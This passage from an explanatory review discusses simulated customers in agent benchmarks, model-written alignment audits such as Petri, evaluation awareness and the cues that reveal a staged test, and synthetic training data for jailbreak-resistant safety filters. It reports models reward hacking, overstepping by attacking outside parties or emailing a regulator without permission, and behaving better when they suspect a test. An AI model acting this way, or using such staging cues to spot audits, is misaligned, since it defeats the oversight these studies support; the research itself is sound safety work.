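The agent's success rate on each kind of request is the same in both cases. The 12-point gap is the difference in the share of clear requests (30 points) multiplied by the difference in success rate between the two kinds (40 points).

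An easy mix can also lead the developer to choose the wrong agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds with 75% of clear requests and 60% of unclear ones. It scores lower than the first agent with the simulated customers (73.5%) but higher with the real ones (69%).

The first agent's scores resemble the measured rates of 77.8% and 63.6% only because of the invented numbers. Zhou and colleagues did not sort the conversations into clear and unclear, so they can't say how much of the gap comes from the mix. People may also have failed some tasks for reasons largely unrelated to realism.

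### Errors in both directions

Agents don't always score higher with simulated customers than with real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from zero to five successes out of five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

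| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest three | 0% | 30.8% |
| Three of moderate difficulty | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50.0% | 45.2% |

The simulated customers made the moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were with people, and the hardest tasks look harder. The second result is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. A success rate can't fall below 0%, so any error on the hardest tasks had to make them look too hard. Five runs are also too few to measure difficulty well, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five. The gap on the moderately difficult tasks is harder to dismiss because chance could have moved their success rates in either direction, but it comes from only three tasks.

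An overall average can hide such errors. With White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the simulated customers. But the two success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the six difficulty levels.

Among Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the average difference from the simulated rates was 20.3 points. The lower success rate remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that wording caused the gap. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for the comparison group and 33.4% for the African American Vernacular English speakers, but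 only 22 people were in the latter group.

Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the simulated customer. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai brought its results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved its results 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants. Telling it to be less polite improved the match for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and worsened it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points.

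Some of these shifts are probably noise. After the change in politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that prompts matter. But if an agent succeeds on a task half the time, two sets of five runs will differ in success rate about 75% of the time, even with the same prompt.

### What the human comparisons can't settle

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who had caused each failure. The customer caused 62.2% of the failures with people but 40.0% of those with simulated customers, while the agent caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who read only the simulated failures would therefore see relatively few misunderstandings that began with the customer.

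This result also shows a weakness in both τ-bench studies, where the people were playing roles too. A participant who overlooks a line in the instructions may ask for the wrong lamp and fail the task, but a real customer has no instructions to misread. Some of the gap between people and simulated customers may therefore come from participants' careless reading.

Role-playing could also make people easier to serve than real customers, because the participants had no money at stake and little reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which people played their part badly or answered the later survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter might have removed some odd but genuine behaviour from the human data. The agent's success rate with real customers could be above or below 63.6%.

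The benchmark also has faults. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures in the shop tasks and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Later audits found more problems with tasks and scoring. Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said it had in 70.6% of the cases the program marked as failures, and said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the cases the program marked as successes.

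Either the customer or the program can be wrong in these cases. A customer can't see the database and may not notice a wrong refund, while the program may reject a reasonable solution that its designers didn't foresee. Real and simulated customers faced the same tasks and the same program, so many of these errors should affect both success rates. But the errors won't fully cancel out in the comparison if real customers reach unforeseen solutions more often than simulated ones.

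### Stronger models as customers

If simulated customers are unrealistic because the models playing them are weak, better models should solve the problem. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave each model an overall score for its similarity to people, from 0 to 100. The score averages six parts: the four dimensions of behaviour, how closely the agent's success rates matched those with people, and how closely the model's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. For each kind of behaviour, the similarity is

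$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ is the human rate. GPT-4o's 1.0% of very short messages, compared with 29.0% for people, gives it a similarity of only 6.7 on that measure.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer and stronger models were not reliably better.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
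|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 62.1 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |

The score compares average behaviour, so it is a poor test of whether a model reproduces rare customers. A model could match the average rate of angry messages by making every customer slightly annoyed, without producing a furious one.

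Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, suggest that progress has been lacking because developers train chat models to be helpful and complete, while users are often neither. In one test, a model played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. In the user role, GPT-4o answered its own question about 61% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 20% of the time.

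More recent models may be even easier customers. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They compare this with a 63.6% success rate with human customers. Zhou and colleagues measured the same rate with GPT-5.2 as the agent, so if Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap could be due to the better agent.

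### Prompts and models that imitate users

The easiest remedy is to prompt the model to act like a more realistic customer. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona prompt instructing GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks.

| | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
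|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of customer's words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall similarity to people | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated customer less polite and less quick to share everything, as intended. But it also made the customer too uncertain, and emotional messages became rarer even though the prompt included an instruction to show frustration. Overall similarity fell by 6.3 points. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better one might work. This one may have failed partly because it gave every simulated customer the same list of traits, whereas only some real customers are unsure or annoyed.

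Naous and colleagues instead trained Llama 3 8B to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's, using about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, also received a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, so that researchers could steer it. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an instruction-tuned one.

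UserLM-8b resembled real chatbot users much more closely than GPT-4o did. Its opening messages varied in wording as much as real ones, and it was far better at judging when to end a conversation. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in 65 maths and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

UserLM-8b revealed somewhat less of the information needed for the tasks than GPT-4o did, and it often added demands of its own, such as a name for the program's main function. Real users do both, but Naous and colleagues didn't have people attempt the same tasks, so it's unclear whether the lower score of 57.4% is closer to what real users would get.

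On τ-bench, UserLM-8b did not act much like a customer. It scored 62.0 for similarity, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Its messages averaged 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success with such models to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. Training a small model to imitate people who chat with ChatGPT apparently doesn't prepare it to play a shop's customer with a detailed request.

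Phan and colleagues' simulator, also called MIMESIS, adds two kinds of training. The first uses conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The second rewards the model for acting out 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements or refusing to answer a question. The most common of these behaviours in the real conversations was judging the assistant by a standard the user never mentioned, which would be easy to miss in a transcript.

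The agent's success rate on τ-bench was within 10.3 points of the human figure when the simulator had been trained to imitate users, whether by Phan and colleagues or by others, and at least 14.9 points away when the simulator was a general-purpose model. If the human figure does come from a weaker agent, the trained simulators' true errors could be larger or smaller.

### Agents trained with simulated customers

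Unrealistic simulated customers may do more harm in training than in testing, because training changes the agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, with people as the final judges. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat.

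The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants at once, and to choose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistants compared | Share of choices won by the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, and untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with imitation of real users, and untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with imitation of real users, and trained with role-playing user | 57.3% |

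Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that same user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. A developer who tested it only with the role-playing user would have greatly overestimated how much the training improved it for these people.

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped, but not enough to match the imitation of real users. On a benchmark built from real requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving each simulated user a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient one, raised this to 61.3%, while training with the imitation of real users instead raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player made no significant difference, whereas a larger imitation model raised the win rate to 75.0%. The benchmark's requests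 also come from WildChat, which may favour the imitation models, but the study with people doesn't have that problem.

This is the best evidence here that realistic simulated users produce better assistants. However, it concerns small models and writing tasks, and the assistants had no tools or policy to follow. Phan and colleagues trained agents on a wider range of tasks. Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and the advantage held with all nine simulated users that were not used in training either agent. The researchers did not test the agents with people.

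In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants improved more when the simulated user supplied the reward than when a separate judge model did. Using this reward could be risky if the simulated user rates assistants too generously. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale and overestimated how human it seemed by 55%.

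Making simulated customers harder to understand is not enough to produce a better agent. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced random sentences in the customer's messages with a note that they were inaudible. An agent trained with fully informative customers succeeded in 53.9% of τ²-bench shop tasks with such customers, but in only 41.2% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced. An agent trained with sentences replaced in the same way did no better under that condition, succeeding in 39.2% of tasks, and succeeded in only 47.1% with fully informative customers.

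Telling agents that the customer's messages might be incomplete didn't help either. On a set of booking tasks, they asked for missing information five times as often, but their success rate barely changed. Bao and colleagues got better results with a training method in which the agent writes down what the task requires and what is still missing. The method then compares attempts that reached the same situation to work out which replies helped. With 40% of sentences missing, it raised the success rate on the booking tasks from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger of two small agents. The gain on τ²-bench was only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, since repeated runs of a single setup on the booking tasks differed by up to 6.1 points.

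These results are consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, because random gaps make messages difficult without making them realistic. Real customers tend to leave out what they think is obvious. Bao and colleagues' simulated customer responds as if it had already given the missing details, and sentences may also be missing from its answer to a follow-up question. A model trained on real messages can learn which details people usually omit, and an agent can then learn which questions are worth asking.

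## Alignment audits written by models

An alignment audit places a model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. In many audits, a model also writes the whole situation, including any simulated customer, the employer, the files, the tools and whatever the tools return. For the shop's agent, the situation might involve a manager who orders it to hide a dangerous fault in a kettle. This synthetic data is meant to supply such rare cases, but the model being tested may recognize the test and behave better than it would with a real manager.

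### From written questions to staged situations

Earlier model-written evaluations were multiple-choice questions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues released about 24,500 of them on 16 subjects, such as whether a model seeks power or wealth. Language models wrote roughly two-thirds of the questions and people wrote the rest. One question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a human double-checking it. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

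*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project, compared models' answers to human-written and model-written questions. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about power and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 subjects, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The researchers narrowed it to two or three points by having a newer model write fresh questions, but only after they told it to use topics from the human-written set. So the two original sets probably differed partly in the situations they covered. This doesn't show that the human-written questions are better, and a judge model rated their quality slightly lower, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

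Questions like these measure only what a model says about itself. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test what models do. An audit with Petri has five parts:

1. **Seed instruction.** A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. For example, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used seeds in which a user wants a program to pass a test that no correct code can pass, and asks the model not to change the test.
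2. **Auditor.** A language model reads the seed, plans the audit, writes the standing instructions for the target (the model under test) and plays the user.
3. **Invented tools.** The auditor makes up tools, such as a command for opening files. When the target uses one, no file exists, so the auditor writes contents that fit the story.
4. **Second attempts.** If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
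5. **Judge.** Another model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other faults.

In this example, the target fails if it edits the impossible test. Editing the test is reward hacking, a shortcut that meets a task's literal requirements but defeats its purpose.

Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds, which the company considered too few to explore many possible edge cases. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns may have influenced the models more than any consistent aim of reducing harm. The auditors are also language models, so the scenarios they write may follow the same patterns, which could further limit the cases they cover.

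Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seeds.

### How recognizing a test distorts the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that this recognition can change a model's behaviour. Researchers changed how often a model took covert actions by inserting thoughts about being tested into its written reasoning or removing them. Models that mention a test often behave more safely. What a model learned about evaluations in training may also make it behave more safely when it doesn't mention a test.

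Suppose the shop's agent hides the kettle's fault in 10% of the cases it classifies as real, but in only 1% of those it classifies as tests. Its audit score then depends on how often it classifies the audit's cases as tests.

| Share of audits the agent recognizes | Share in which it hides the fault |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1.5% |

A new version that recognized 95% of audits instead of 80% would look nearly twice as safe, even if it behaved the same as before with real managers.

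The error can also go the other way. If the agent concludes that the customers don't exist, it may see no harm in deceiving them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures models' suspicion that they are in a simulation separately from their suspicion that they are in an alignment test. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They used Petri to simulate 100 cybersecurity exercises and checked whether eight models would attack parties outside the exercise.

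In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether services such as GitHub, a code-sharing website, were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fake in its reasoning, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the rest. The question is sensible here because genuine cybersecurity exercises can include simulated parts.

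Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better behaviour rather than better detection of tests, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

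### Task cues and staging cues

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of suspicion that a scenario is a test: the task and its staging. The manager's instruction to hide the fault is suspicious as a task, because few real managers would give it to a customer-service agent. The staging is suspicious when an order is numbered 12345 or every email in the inbox concerns the kettle. An auditor can remove these staging cues but must keep the manager's instruction, because the test depends on it.

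Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) made two changes meant to reduce the staging cues. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten before the target sees them. It also revised the seeds to use more specific names and places, remove hints that nobody was watching, and introduce temptations later and less obviously.

On Claude models, the classifier and the new seeds together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. If their effects were independent, the combined reduction would be about 51%, so the two seem to remove mostly different cues. These figures count only suspicions that the models expressed. Anthropic expects unexpressed awareness to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

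Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the subtler temptations. In the shop, the manager's email might now sit among forty about late deliveries, and the agent might never open it. The audit would then record good behaviour in a situation the agent never encountered. A developer would need to check that the agent had read the email before counting such a result.

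### Comparing audits with real conversations

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about tests misses some cases. Kissane and colleagues instead used the realism win rate. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the one it considers more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. Ordinary Petri audits for reward hacking scored 4.6%.

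A low win rate doesn't always mean the staging is poor. Kissane and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, and it tended to mistake real chats containing harmful requests for tests. In about 1% of their answers to real harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 mentioned that they might be in a test.

The result also depends on which transcript the judge sees first. In a separate experiment with ten audits and ten real chats, judges tended to prefer whichever transcript came second. Moving an audit from first to second raised its average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Even with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 picked the audits in 28% to 45% of pairs, although it had rated none of them above any real chat when it scored each transcript alone. Win rates are therefore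 more useful for comparing two ways of building an audit, with the same judge and procedure, than for deciding whether an audit is realistic enough.

Simulated users, like simulated customers, tend to write too neatly. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program used the measure to test whether having a base model write the user messages would help. They gave the base model many real messages from WildChat, each paired with a short description. During an audit, the auditor described a message, and the base model wrote several versions for the auditor to choose from. The audits tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

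A judge now mistook the first message for a real one 47% of the time, up from 23%, but whole audits looked no more real than before, perhaps because other flaws remained. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still often gave as a reason that the story was too tidy or that the subject was plainly a test.

The judge also flagged harmful subjects as suspicious in real chats, so that objection is weak evidence about the quality of the audits. But it rarely described a real conversation as too tidy, so a tidy story is a sign that a conversation was staged. Better wording can't remove that sign while the auditor still plans how the story unfolds. For example, if a user in distress reveals one worrying detail per message, each worse than the last, the conversation will look invented even if every message sounds natural.

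### Starting from real material

Kissane and colleagues had more success with coding audits. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and program code to copy or adapt. The average win rate for reward-hacking audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated program to keep track of.

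The library helped much less when the task looked like a test. In one scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to 0% with the library and the original seed. With a more detailed seed, the win rate was 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it.

Souly and colleagues found a similar contrast using their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They recreated the tasks in a version of Petri with realistic copies of Claude Code's instructions and tools, then asked models to tell the recreations from real sessions. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

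The models were much better at spotting the test in scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. Without being asked, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the models had taken the scenarios for ordinary work.

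Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, built audits from 100 real, public coding sessions. They cut each session at a natural pause and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a small temptation, such as a colleague's login details in a nearby file when the target model's own had stopped working. In a comparison of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the real sessions they continued and higher than the 0.29 for audits that Petri generated from scratch. None of the 900 audit transcripts contained a statement by the model that it was in a test, and only five contained an uncertain remark about one.

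Each finished audit includes the real opening, so these scores don't show that the invented part would look real on its own. But the target sees both parts too, so the mixture is the right thing to test. A greater limitation is that some situations are hard to build from a real opening. Login details can turn up in almost any coding session, but it is hard to steer a session about a web page's layout toward an order to hide a dangerous fault.

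Anthropic has used a related method with private data. According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes audits that start from selected internal Claude Code sessions.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write only the next reply, without using an auditor. Evaluation awareness was close to its level in real use. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

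The method greatly underestimated the rate of one behavior, a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

Replaying conversations tests a model only on situations that appear in the sampled logs, and these will rarely include anything like the manager's order. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for such tail risks.

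### When real material lowers the score

If recognizing a test makes a model behave better, a more realistic audit should uncover more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking when they added real material. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found a large decrease in misbehaviour.

Researchers gave auditors a real program to draw on and scored reward hacking from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average score was lower when it had the program, falling from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were near the minimum with or without the program, so those tests couldn't show a reduction. Scores also fell in three of four combinations when the researchers used a different scenario with Kissane and colleagues' library.

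Realism ratings rose by more than a point in the two combinations where hacking fell, and barely changed in the others. One possible reason is that a real program limits the auditor's freedom to invent a tempting situation, which Slater and colleagues suggested before the experiment but did not test directly. If so, the target may have behaved better because the situations were less tempting.

Scores instead rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, when the auditor could read the target's earlier attempts at a benchmark for reward hacking. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor read only the benchmark's abstract. A Petri score therefore depends heavily on what the auditor knows, and developers shouldn't interpret it as the frequency of misbehaviour in real use.

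### Revising each move

An auditor can also improve realism by using more computation on each move. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor write four versions of every message or tool result. A separate copy of the target explained what made each version look like a test, and the auditor revised that version up to twice. The copy then compared the versions in pairs, and the audit continued with the winner.

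For coding audits, the researchers also ran the target inside its usual harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The target then saw the same instructions and tool definitions as in real use, but the auditor still invented the tool results. The table shows realism win rates, with the target model as the judge. The last two columns use a smaller set of coding scenarios.

| Target | Usual audit | With revision | Usual coding audit | With real harness |
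|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Revision helped with every target, but most of the audits remained easy to recognize. The harness made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In coding audits, combining the harness with a form of revision worked best for every target, though GPT-5.5's win rate was still only 9%.

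The same model criticized the drafts and judged the finished audits, so some of the gain may reflect how that model rates realism. This matters less here than in most experiments, because the audit only has to seem real to that model.

The gap remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary coding tasks, which had no suspicious subject. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, whereas the 62% accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured corresponds to a 38% win rate. The newer models may be better at detecting tests. They also had an easier comparison, because each recreation appeared beside the real session for the same task.

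The revisions also tended to move audits away from the situation in the seed. The easiest way to make a dangerous scenario more believable is to make it less dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 as the target and fell less with the others. GPT-5.5's feedback took the audit's purpose into account in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

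Making the audits more realistic changed which faults they found. In the usual audits, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse because the harm was obvious. In the revised ones, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after it had noted the problem in its reasoning. A developer who ran only the usual audits would have underestimated how often the model does this.

GPT-5.5, however, appeared safer in the revised audits. Much of its worrying behaviour had consisted of drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator without permission. These acts happened only when there was documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The revised audits never produced that combination, so they didn't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to it.

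### Whether to test a rare case that looks unreal

Some important situations may always look like tests. Souly and colleagues argue that task cues matter less than they seem to, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. Suppose developers stage the kettle order 1,000 times for every time a real manager gives it. If the agent can't tell the staged orders from the real one, it should put the odds of a test at 1,000 to 1 every time. It would then treat the real manager as it treated the invented ones. The audit would predict its behaviour correctly, even though the agent was almost certain that it was in a test.

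This reasoning fails when an audit contains a staging cue, because such cues appear only in audits. Improving the staging is therefore worthwhile even if the win rate never gets near 50%. The fairest comparison would be with real conversations about equally strange matters, but few exist.

Staging is far from perfect, so good and bad results deserve different weight. If the agent refuses to hide the fault after noting that the order is probably a test, a developer learns little about what it would do for a real manager. The developer learns more if the agent hides the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention simulations in real use. An agent that deceives customers whenever it thinks they are invented will harm real customers when it is wrong.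 The audit may still overestimate how often this would happen in real use, since the agent might be more careful if it believed the customers were real.

A scenario can also make sense to people without being common. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 test scenarios from model-written and human-written material and had people rate 100 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scenarios averaged 4.35 for clarity and 3.86 for plausibility in real use. They attribute the lower plausibility score to deliberate attacks, which they consider essential to the test. A developer who kept only the most plausible scenarios would probably remove many of these attacks. The ratings don't show whether a model would recognize the scenarios as tests.

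## Synthetic data made to include rare cases

Developers have to invent examples of situations that their logs don't contain, such as the manager's order to hide a fault. This need is the best argument for synthetic data, and the best evidence for it comes from safety filters. These are classifiers that screen the messages sent to a model, its answers, or both, and block any that break a policy. Few of the shop's customers ask for someone else's address, and perhaps none has done so in Thai, but a language model can write a thousand such requests in an afternoon.

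### From a written policy to a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters for Anthropic's models from a written policy that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. They call this policy a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

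A model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests wrote queries on the subjects in both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers translated and reworded the examples to add variety, and had a model write attempts to get around the filter. They also added harmless text from contractors, but no customer conversations. They then fine-tuned one model to screen prompts and another to screen answers word by word as they appear.

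The prototype was very hard to defeat but unusable because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the blocking thresholds, and varied the examples in more ways. Refusals fell to about 1.74% under the prototype's policy, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With a narrower policy on chemical weapons, the filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points.

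Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the synthetic training data in *Constitutional Classifiers++* but changed the filter, which now classifies each answer together with its prompt. A check on the guarded model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, selects about 5.5% of traffic for further checking.

| Version | Refusals on real traffic | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
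| Prototype | About 44% | No attack got even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions |
| Improved, same policy | About 1.74% | Testers did not target this version |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above the unfiltered model | Blocked 95% of automated attempts, compared with 14% without filters |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

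At these refusal rates, if the shop received 10,000 messages a day, the prototype would block 4,400 of them and the 2026 system would block 5. The rows are not strictly comparable because the policies, guarded models and attacks differed.

The 95% figure is good evidence that a filter can learn more than the examples in its training data, because those attempts used techniques missing from that data. But the attempts all concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the policy already covered.

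There is weaker evidence that the 2026 system resists attacks better than its predecessor. In 695,000 attempts on the earlier system, testers had found 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments to testers partway through the series of tests.

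The 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is a much better measure of how much the filter inconveniences users than any benchmark score. It is weak evidence about missed attacks, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations were among the other 99.95%. Before that test, both groups had also used real conversations from WildChat to set the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the filter further.

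### Hard negatives

Harmless questions about a forbidden subject are the hardest to let through. Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemist would probably have a worse experience than the average user.

The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. "What's the delivery address on my order?" is a hard negative for "What's the delivery address on my neighbour's order?" If the filter were trained only on the second message and questions about kettles, it could learn to block every message containing the word "address".

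*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter built around such pairs. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful one, a model wrote harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as journalism or teaching. The developers also included ordinary harmless messages, because a filter can wrongly flag those too. On average across seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two filter models, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

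The developers warn that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which makes a filter look more accurate than it is, so they based the style of their synthetic prompts on real text. Benchmarks alone can't show how well this worked for any particular product's users.

### Seventy-four generators

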